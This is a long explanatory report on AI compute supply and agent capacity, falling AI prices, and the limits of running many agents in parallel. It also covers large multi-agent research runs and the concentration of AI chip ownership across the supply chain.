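Li estimated the 4.6-fold growth with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. Computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of it could serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, largely because newer chips made up more of the stock.

Epoch AI expects the pace to slow, and a simplified example shows why it should. Suppose all chips sold before mid-2025 share one old design, and all chips sold since share one new design and provide 62% of the total computing power. For the average number of agents served per unit of computing power to rise 1.8-fold, each new unit must serve about 2.25 times as many agents as an old one.

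If the stock grows 2.5-fold over the next year and the design does not improve, new chips will provide 85% of the computing power, but the average will rise by only another 16%, so agent capacity will grow about 2.9-fold. Once almost every chip is new, capacity can grow only as fast as computing power.

Rubin could delay this slowdown. In Nvidia's provisional tests of Kimi K3, it had a 32-fold lead per chip over the GB300. If even part of that lead holds, agent capacity could jump again as Rubin chips make up more of the installed stock.

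### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Developers rarely say how much computing their models use, so researchers look at prices instead. Roodman found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 13-fold a year. The study tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a roughly 725-fold drop in price.

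Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance. They drop 66% per quarter at that point, or 75-fold a year, and 32% per quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins, which make AI cheaper without letting the same chips run more agents.

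Better hardware explains part of the fall. Hardware performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If each unit of that performance also serves 1.8 times as many agents each year, hardware accounts for a factor of about 2.7 a year. The remaining factor of about 5 includes both software gains and changes in profit margins, so the software gain alone may be smaller.

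Serving software can still improve, but the possible gains are limited. Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their maximum arithmetic speed and 30% of their maximum memory bandwidth. Using all of the bandwidth would roughly triple output where memory bandwidth is the limit. Further gains would have to come from techniques that read the weights less often, such as speculative decoding, or from models that need less computing.

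Other price studies find much slower declines. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculated that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Economy prices therefore fall about 47% per year, while Roodman found a fall of that size every quarter. Du tracks the price of a token within each tier, which doesn't reflect how much better today's economy models are than those of a few years ago.

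Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted for quality, using 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers, and still found that prices fell by only about half per year. This result probably differs from Roodman's partly because Roodman counts only the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index draws on prices across the market, including those of sellers slow to cut them.

When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated rate of price decline changed by 0.49 log points a year, against a headline rate of 0.73. A 13-fold annual fall measured on five benchmarks could be similarly sensitive, so it is safer to read it as "very fast" than as a precise rate.

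### The same ability or the best model

Most people who buy AI for difficult work keep moving to better models, which tend to use more tokens. Zhu found that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models raised token use faster than token prices fell. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that harder tasks often require more steps, and a developer has to pay for those steps every time the model does the task, while training costs can be spread over all the model's users.

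The difference compounds quickly. Suppose a stock of chips can run 1 million workers on the best model available today, and the hardware's capacity for agents grows threefold a year, close to the 2.9-fold in the example above.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers as able as today's best model (software gain of 5× a year) | 1 million | 15 million | 225 million |
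| Workers on the newest model, if each needs as much computing as today | 1 million | 3 million | 9 million |
| Workers on the newest model, if each needs twice as much every year | 1 million | 1.5 million | 2.25 million |

After two years, the highest count is 100 times the lowest, although the hardware is the same in every row. The top row is relevant to a company that wants AI to answer routine emails, because a model that can do the job today will still be able to do it in two years. The lower rows are more relevant to a laboratory that wants AI to do leading research. The laboratory would have only a few million AI workers, but each would be more capable than any in the top row, and it might need that ability more than it needs a larger number of workers.

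The 225 million figure also depends on software gains continuing at fivefold a year. If they were twofold, the top row would end at 36 million, still four times the middle row. The distinction therefore matters even if Roodman's figures greatly overstate the technical progress behind falling prices.

### What limits the supply of chips

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint on AI hardware, according to Li and Bye. It limits the number of agents because manufacturers need it to build each chip and operators need it to hold each session's cache. Longer sessions need larger caches, which makes the shortage worse.

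Advanced packaging is the other main bottleneck in the AI 2027 forecast. A factory with plenty of memory and processors still can't finish an accelerator without it.

Making the processors themselves seems less of a constraint for now. The leading factories also make processors for phones and computers, and can shift a larger share of their output to AI. Broadcom's quarterly shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and more powerful designs account for the rest of the doubling in computing power. But one company's shipments are weak evidence of the industry's limit, since Google may have secured memory and packaging that a competitor would otherwise have used.

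Finished chips then need buildings and electricity. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI found. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site is larger by then, growth in the largest site's capacity will have slowed to a doubling about every 11 months.

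A power shortage limits the number of agents less than the number of chips, because newer chips serve many more agents per megawatt. An operator who can't get more electricity can replace old chips with new ones and run more agents in the same building. But the new chips need memory and packaging, so the supply of those then limits growth instead.

Capital may become the most important limit over a few years. If the computing power sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it each year, spending on chips has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026. At that growth rate it would pass $2.8 trillion two years later, assuming that spending on buildings and power grows as fast as spending on chips.

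The largest spenders are already running short of cash from their own businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow or sell shares to keep spending, but they then depend on investors who expect AI to be profitable.

If annual spending on chips stopped growing, the number of chips would still rise, and better chips alone would make sales of computing power grow 1.49-fold a year. From its mid-2026 level, total computing power would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, with annual growth approaching 1.5-fold after that. Investors could therefore slow the growth in capacity considerably without cancelling any existing projects.

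A developer that can outbid others might not hit any of these limits soon. METR assessed AI research at Anthropic and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, according to a summary by the website Globaia. However, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding also concerns progress at one company, whose compute can grow faster than the world's supply if the company takes a larger share.

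Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI warns that leading developers cannot keep growing this way once they use most of the world's AI chips. They could then expand only as fast as total chip production, and Epoch AI thinks speeding up the whole industry would require dramatic economic changes.

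### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use only some of their chips to run agents for customers. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving users or the final training runs of its released models. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated that inference used about 44% of OpenAI's chips.

A developer could run more agents by stopping its other work. Raising the share of its compute that runs agents from 44% to 100% would multiply its agents by about 2.3, but the developer could do this only once, and it would give up the research that produces better and more efficient models. Much of the software gain comes from that research, and at fivefold a year, that gain would exceed the 2.3-fold increase within about six months.

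Training's demand for chips is also growing. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, roughly twice as fast as the world's computing capacity grew in the latest year. Longer training runs can account for some of the difference, but the rest requires each new model to use a larger share of the world's capacity while it trains.

Developers' use of agents for research is also blurring the boundary between research and inference. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That can't continue for long, because doubling every month for a year would multiply spending by 4,096. While it lasts, a developer's staff and customers are competing for the same chips.

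### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared potential demand for output tokens with its estimate of what the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could supply, 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second. Supply would grow about 3.4-fold a year, in line with the trend in computing power at the time.

Epoch AI estimated demand from software engineers, the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which implies about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If the same share of all software engineers used AI at the Meta or Apple rates, total demand would be 200 million to 4 billion output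 tokens per second.

The chips could meet even the top of that range if requests were short. With 128,000 input tokens per request, which is plausible for coding agents, the chips could produce only 500 million tokens per second and would fall well short.

Demand also appeared to be growing much faster than supply, at about tenfold a year. Google's token count had grown at about that rate, as had the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers. If demand were a tenth of supply today, it would catch up in a little over two years, assuming supply grows at Epoch AI's figure of 3.4-fold a year. At the more recent figure of 4.6-fold, it would take less than a year longer.

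The tenfold growth is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because it measures tokens that providers had enough chips to process. Epoch AI acknowledges that smaller and more efficient models arguably made this growth possible, and that it doesn't know the size of the models behind the totals. Processing ten times as many tokens with smaller models may take much less than ten times the hardware.

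AI companies' behaviour is more direct evidence that capacity was short in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Anthropic had also lowered a default setting for how its model thinks. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as its coding agent, Codex, reached 4 million developers a week.

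Limits at peak hours strongly suggest scarcity, because a company with idle chips would have little reason to discourage use at particular times of day. The restrictions on outside tools are harder to interpret. Agents can use far more tokens than a flat monthly fee pays for, so Anthropic might have blocked the tools to save money even if it had spare chips.

A shortage would affect some users more than others. Epoch AI expects the price of large models to rise and the most productive uses, such as coding, to outbid the rest. Everyday users would move to smaller models, which are improving fast enough that these users might lose little. Scarcity would therefore shift much of the world's work from the best model to models at a fixed level of ability, and the same chips can run many more instances of those.

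### Could there be too many chips?

Evans argued in *Ways to think about token pricing* (July 2026) that the shortage was temporary, because at least a trillion dollars of data-centre investment was coming, inference was becoming more efficient, and the sudden demand behind it came from only one field, software development. If other fields are slow to adopt agents, new capacity could arrive before there is enough work for it.

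Li and Bye's revenue comparison supports this concern. At current prices, developers' revenue on its current path would pay for only a small part of the compute shipped through 2027. But prices will probably fall, and people may find many more uses for cheaper AI.

Construction times make it easy to build too much or too little. A company that starts a gigawatt site now has to guess how much demand there will be in two years. Demand will be 100 times as large when the site opens if it keeps growing tenfold a year, but only four times as large if growth slows to twofold. No builder can plan for both, and a shortage in 2026 is little evidence of which is more likely.

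A chip glut would not change the number of agents that could run, since idle chips can still be used. Chips would become cheaper to rent, and owners would order fewer new ones. Capacity growth would slow later, as growth in sales of computing power fell toward the rate at which chips improve, or below it if buyers cut spending.

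## Do a million copies do the work of a million people?

A million copies can do about as much as a million equally able people if each has a separate job, such as answering a different customer's email. On a single project, each extra copy tends to add less than the one before, because some steps have to wait for others and copies repeat one another's work. Large groups of people have these problems too. Copies can share information much more easily than people, but they tend to make the same mistakes.

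### Steps that have to happen in order

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to predict how much faster a program will run on more processors. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress. If a fraction f of a job can go S times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ S)

Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days. Copies can divide 95% of the work perfectly among themselves, but the other 5% has to happen in sequence.

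| Copies | Speed-up | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 9.75 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 5.95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.10 |
| 1 million | just under 20 | 5.00 |

No number of copies can speed the project up more than 20 times, because five days of sequential work always remain. Going from 1,000 copies to a million saves a little over two hours.

The law limits how quickly one project can finish, but not how many projects can run at the same time. The same million copies could form 50,000 teams of 20, each completing one such project in less than ten days. An owner with many separate projects therefore gets far more from a million copies than an owner with one urgent project.

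Faster copies also raise the limit if AI does the sequential steps. At 10 times human speed, the five days become half a day, and the project can finish 200 times as fast as with one person. The extra speed doesn't help if the sequential steps are chemical reactions or court hearings.

### Diminishing returns in research

Economists often assume that research effort grows with the number of researchers, N, raised to a power below one:

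research effort = N^λ

If λ is 0.5, a million researchers achieve only as much as a thousand would if their efforts added up perfectly. If λ is 0.8, they achieve as much as about 63,000. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes diminishing returns to parallel labour in its model of how quickly AI could improve its own software.

The formula applies to people as well as copies, so it doesn't mean that a million copies are worth only a thousand people. If a field with 1,000 human researchers gains enough equally able copies to bring the total to a million, its workforce grows 1,000-fold and its research effort about 32-fold.

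Diminishing returns also weaken the argument that doubling an AI developer's compute more than doubles its output. In Epoch AI's formula, doubling the compute for both training and inference can have the same effect as quadrupling the number of workers. The formula assumes that output rises in proportion to the number of copies, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of workers only doubles the research effort, so doubling compute doubles research effort at most.

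Tasks that AI can't do limit research in another way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most that a group of L human researchers could achieve with unlimited compute:

maximum research capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI can do 95% of the tasks and σ is close to 0, the maximum is 20 times what the people could do alone, because they can all work on the remaining 5%. This is the same limit as in the Amdahl example. If σ is 0.5, the maximum is 400 times. How tightly a small share of human tasks limits output therefore depends on σ, which is hard to measure. Jones likewise concludes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on how many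 tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

### Epoch AI's model of parallel research

Under the N^λ formula, research can go at any speed, given enough researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would still have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

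Trammell's model adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, do it in parallel and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once and software that coordinates teams of agents. The amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology.

The model assumes that AI has fully automated research, so better AI leads to more AI researchers, who improve AI further. There are then three possible outcomes:

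- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, progress accelerates as much as in the usual models.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

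Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence can't establish whether or when it will happen. He argues that researchers have been scarce for most of history, so past growth is weak evidence of what happens when they are abundant. The model doesn't show that a delay is likely either, because its result depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, which Trammell says researchers have barely studied.

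### What happens when researchers add agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest controlled test so far comparing single agents with teams of up to four. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In others, they reported to a coordinator, debated with one another or did both.

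| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

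The average effect was −0.3%. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, where making an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, one agent looked up a recipe and another checked the inventory, although a single agent could have done both almost instantly.

The experiment gave every team the same total budget as the single agent, so it tested whether dividing a fixed amount of compute among several agents helps, and often it didn't. The owner of a growing stock of chips can instead give each new agent its own compute. Kim and colleagues' results don't show that a fourth agent added this way would be useless. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, and the tests of software and command-line work used only 20 tasks per combination.

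Larger teams of agents use more tokens even when the job stays the same size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build the same web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which they call the efficient size, but the total used for each application kept rising as they added agents. Tokens per agent doesn't account for the quality of the applications or the time they took to build, so eight may not be the best team size.

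Communication can account for part of the extra computation. Eight agents form 28 pairs, 32 form 496 and a million form about 500 billion. If each of a million agents sent every other agent one 100-token message, each would have to read 100 million tokens. A coordinator can avoid most of this traffic, but the other agents may then have to wait for it. Wu and colleagues tried such a structure and found that it produced work of competitive quality with a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

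Running agents in parallel has had mixed results on research tasks. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel improved the result on three of four tasks, by 21% on one, but brought no gain on the fourth, which involved research on a small language model. On the task with the 21% gain, the agents' average best score improved by only 1.2% during the second half of the budget. Letting agents communicate did not prevent such plateaus, but wiping their sessions and starting again helped.

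*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of AI research agents and finds diminishing returns to more agents and to more time. The formula fits the data closely, but it assumes that scores approach 100 as the number of agents grows. It can help an operator who runs a few agents decide whether to add a few more, but it is weak evidence about how a million would perform.

### Duplicated work and shared mistakes

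Agents often duplicate work even when they can see what the others have finished. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents improving software while sharing notes. Two of them independently built the same feature. One then posted a note claiming that area of work, but the other didn't take account of it, and they duplicated a second feature. Both overlaps happened within 13 minutes, and neither repeat improved the best score.

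Assigning roles can reduce the waste. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to speed up small programs that run on AI chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote programs that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those of agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that shared experience but had no roles. If both ranges cover the same seven comparisons, sharing without roles must have done worse than not sharing in at least one of them. One possible reason is that agents who read the same notes settle on the same idea too early.

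Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If three copies made errors independently, a majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time, and with enough copies it would almost never be wrong. If the copies all make the same errors, a vote of a million is right 80% of the time, the same as one copy.

Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their answers contain some randomness and operators can give them different instructions. Trammell considers the lack of diversity a severe limitation today, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, since they can train different copies in different ways.

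Kim and colleagues report that agents working without a coordinator amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents with one. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

### Waiting for experiments, equipment and people

Many experiments can run at once, but each one still takes time. Training a model consists largely of calculations that depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more training runs without necessarily making each run shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that economic models have neglected how long each round of AI improving AI takes. If one round takes three months, only four can happen in a year, however many copies work on each.

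Experiments also compete with the copies for hardware, so the AI 2027 forecast allocates only 6% of the leading company's compute to running AI researchers.

Physical research needs equipment for each worker. *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each of several agents its own robot, and the agents copied successful methods from one another. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method. To work this way, a million agents would need a million robots, or some way to share fewer.

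People become the bottleneck when they have to approve the results. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of coding agents to make progress in several areas of theoretical science, without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced more papers, notes and proofs than the two researchers could review. The researchers estimated that a full review would take months, and found no major scientific error in the part they checked. More agents would have added to the unreviewed work without giving the researchers any more results they could trust.

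### What copies can do that people can't

A new employee may need months to learn how a project works, but a new copy can start with everything another copy has written down. An average person takes more than five hours to read 100,000 tokens, whereas a server with eight Nvidia B300s could in theory process them in under a second. An operator could then start many copies from that point and have each try a different next step.

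Operators can also stop copies as soon as a project no longer needs them, and if a copy gets stuck on a bad idea, they can delete its recent memory. Developers can update every copy to a better model at once. Trammell adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to start a rival company. Because copies can start with identical weights and context and share code and results directly, he thinks switching from human to AI researchers could produce a large one-time jump in the number who can usefully work together.

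These abilities make training and coordination easier, but they don't remove sequential steps or the need for different ideas. Shared context can make the copies think even more alike. A million copies may therefore do more than a million people on a project that requires everyone to have the same detailed knowledge, and less on one that requires many independent points of view.

### Two large runs

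In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down under a smooth outside force. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them worked the whole time, they put in about 880,000 hours, or 440 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. This figure is rough because OpenAI moved agents to this problem from others during the run.

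The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's software tasks, that would equal about 65 to 650 person-years of work. They sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each, so fewer than 6% of the roughly 50 million possible pairs of agents could have exchanged a direct message.

To avoid duplicated work, OpenAI gave groups different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that the equations are always well behaved, and others that they aren't. OpenAI also encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, then used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights and pass them on. It also helped that, unlike most researchers, the agents didn't need a laboratory and could have a computer check their finished proof. Preparing and checking the computer-readable version took another 17 hours.

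A much smaller group of nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They took about 50 hours, or 2.5 person-years by the same count. OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an even smaller effort, in which Anthropic's Claude used about 60 subagents and 31 million tokens. It raised the proven share of zeros lying where the Riemann hypothesis places them from about 42% to more than 66%. Some major results therefore needed only a small fraction of the agents in OpenAI's largest group.

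Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is also disputed. Scientific American reports mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI adopted the approach he and Levent Alpöge were using. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see their work before its release.

Anthropic's search of DNA databases, by contrast, was easy to divide, because one agent could examine some of the proteins without waiting for another to finish. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how copies of Claude surveyed 1.9 billion groups of related proteins and found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria.

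The search used 949 sessions, 215.6 million tokens and 21.5 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). If every session had run for the full 21.5 hours, the total would be about 10 person-years of work. But the average session used only 227,000 tokens, or about one day of human thinking at Epoch AI's rate, and on that basis the total is less than four person-years. Many sessions were probably short or spent much of their time waiting for tools.

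Human scientists did all the laboratory work. When Anthropic announced the discovery, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. A Copenhagen biologist says his team had studied the same enzymes for years and had shared unpublished information with Claude, though Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

Both runs show that large groups of agents can work for most of a day or longer without descending into confusion, and can finish some jobs far sooner than a few people could. Neither shows how much the last thousand agents contributed. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a smaller group on the same problem, and it switched to a better version of its model during the run. A group of 1,000 agents might have found the proof almost as quickly, or might never have found it. Companies are also more likely to publicise runs that succeed.

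Trammell proposes a more informative experiment in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and researchers measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Repeating it with better coordination software would show whether developers can keep raising the point at which extra agents stop helping.

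## Who owns the computers, and what can the owners refuse?

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. The five owners depend on a few chip designers, memory makers and factories. Any of these companies can turn a customer away, and the governments that regulate them can force them to do so. A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, while a refusal to sell chipmaking machines takes years to have its full effect.

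### From chipmaking machines to logins

The table lists who dominates each layer of the supply chain and what they can withhold. The times are rough estimates for a customer with no stockpile.

| Layer | Main suppliers | What they can withhold | Time until it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML for the most advanced lithography | Machines, spare parts, engineers | Weeks for repairs, years for new factories |
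| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Finished processors | Months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory | Months |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei in China | Shipments, software support | Weeks to months |
| Buildings and electricity | Landlords, utilities | A lease, power | Months for a lease, seconds for power |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave | Servers and accounts | Hours |
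| AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Access to closed models | Minutes |
| Users | Businesses and the public | Payment | The next bill |

Refusals near the top of the table take effect slowly because customers keep the chips they already own. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Withholding repairs works faster. In October 2022, new US rules restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, and American equipment makers pulled staff out of Chinese factories within days.

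TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and joins them to their memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In 2020, US rules forced TSMC to stop making chips designed by Huawei. Huawei stockpiled chips during the 120-day grace period, but its phone business still shrank badly. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. TSMC's refusal set Huawei back years and gave China a strong reason to build its own supply.

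Buyers have little bargaining power during a shortage, as the market for high-bandwidth memory shows. All three makers have effectively sold out, and major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. China was also a large buyer. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US controls closed that market.

Huawei has struggled to replace this memory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Countries that the US refuses to supply can't easily turn to Huawei, because it has shelved its global AI chip rollout to serve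 demand at home (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

China also has leverage over chip production. It has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of US chipmakers' equipment and materials, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths, and some foreign car factories paused production within weeks.

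Nvidia designed most of the AI chips now in use. When it has more orders than chips, it can choose whose order to fill first. But its five largest customers provide slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so refusing one of them would be expensive. Of the five, Google depends least on Nvidia because its own TPUs supply most of its computing power.

Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies own the buildings for 60% of their data-centre capacity and rent space for the other 40%. All data centres need electricity, and a Texas law passed in 2025 requires large new ones to cut their power use in a grid emergency. Backup generators can keep a site running only until the fuel runs out.

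### Who holds the chips?

Network World lists the holdings that Epoch AI estimated for each of the five companies. The shares below assume a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
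| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | About 5 million | 24% |

Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' combined share of computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Their share may have changed since, because more than half of the computing power that existed by mid-2026 was less than a year old.

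Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a company as the owner of the chips it controls, even if outside investors own part of the site or a lender has a claim on it. If the company stopped paying, those investors and lenders could gain a say in what happens to the hardware. Meta's Hyperion site will have outside investors as joint owners.

The location of the chips also matters, because a government can regulate or seize chips on its territory. Stewart reports that about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slow.

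China has 10% of the world's computing power, but Chinese companies own only 5%. Smuggled chips probably explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Adding them to the roughly 1.2 million that China had bought legally or made itself gives about 1.9 million, or 9% of the world's total.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and infers which chips it contains from Huawei's chip sales. It estimates that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's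 site in Tennessee, or nearer 5% using another Epoch AI figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2.

Horinger is also growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. China has plenty of electricity for sites like this but too few good chips to fill them.

### Developers as tenants

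Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Who owns most of them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
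| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceXAI |

Together, the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of the world's total. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory don't rent from outside companies, but they compete for chips with other parts of their own companies. DeepMind used about a third of Google's computing power. The rest ran products such as search and advertising or went to cloud customers, including Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main competitors.

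OpenAI and Anthropic have signed very large rental contracts. The sizes below come from the companies' announcements, except Oracle's, which comes from press reports.

| Developer | Supplier | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | 2025 | About $300 billion over five years |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion |
| OpenAI | Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion over seven years, with another $100 billion added in February 2026 |
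| OpenAI | CoreWeave | 2025 | Up to $22.4 billion |
| Anthropic | Google | October 2025 | Up to 1 million TPUs |
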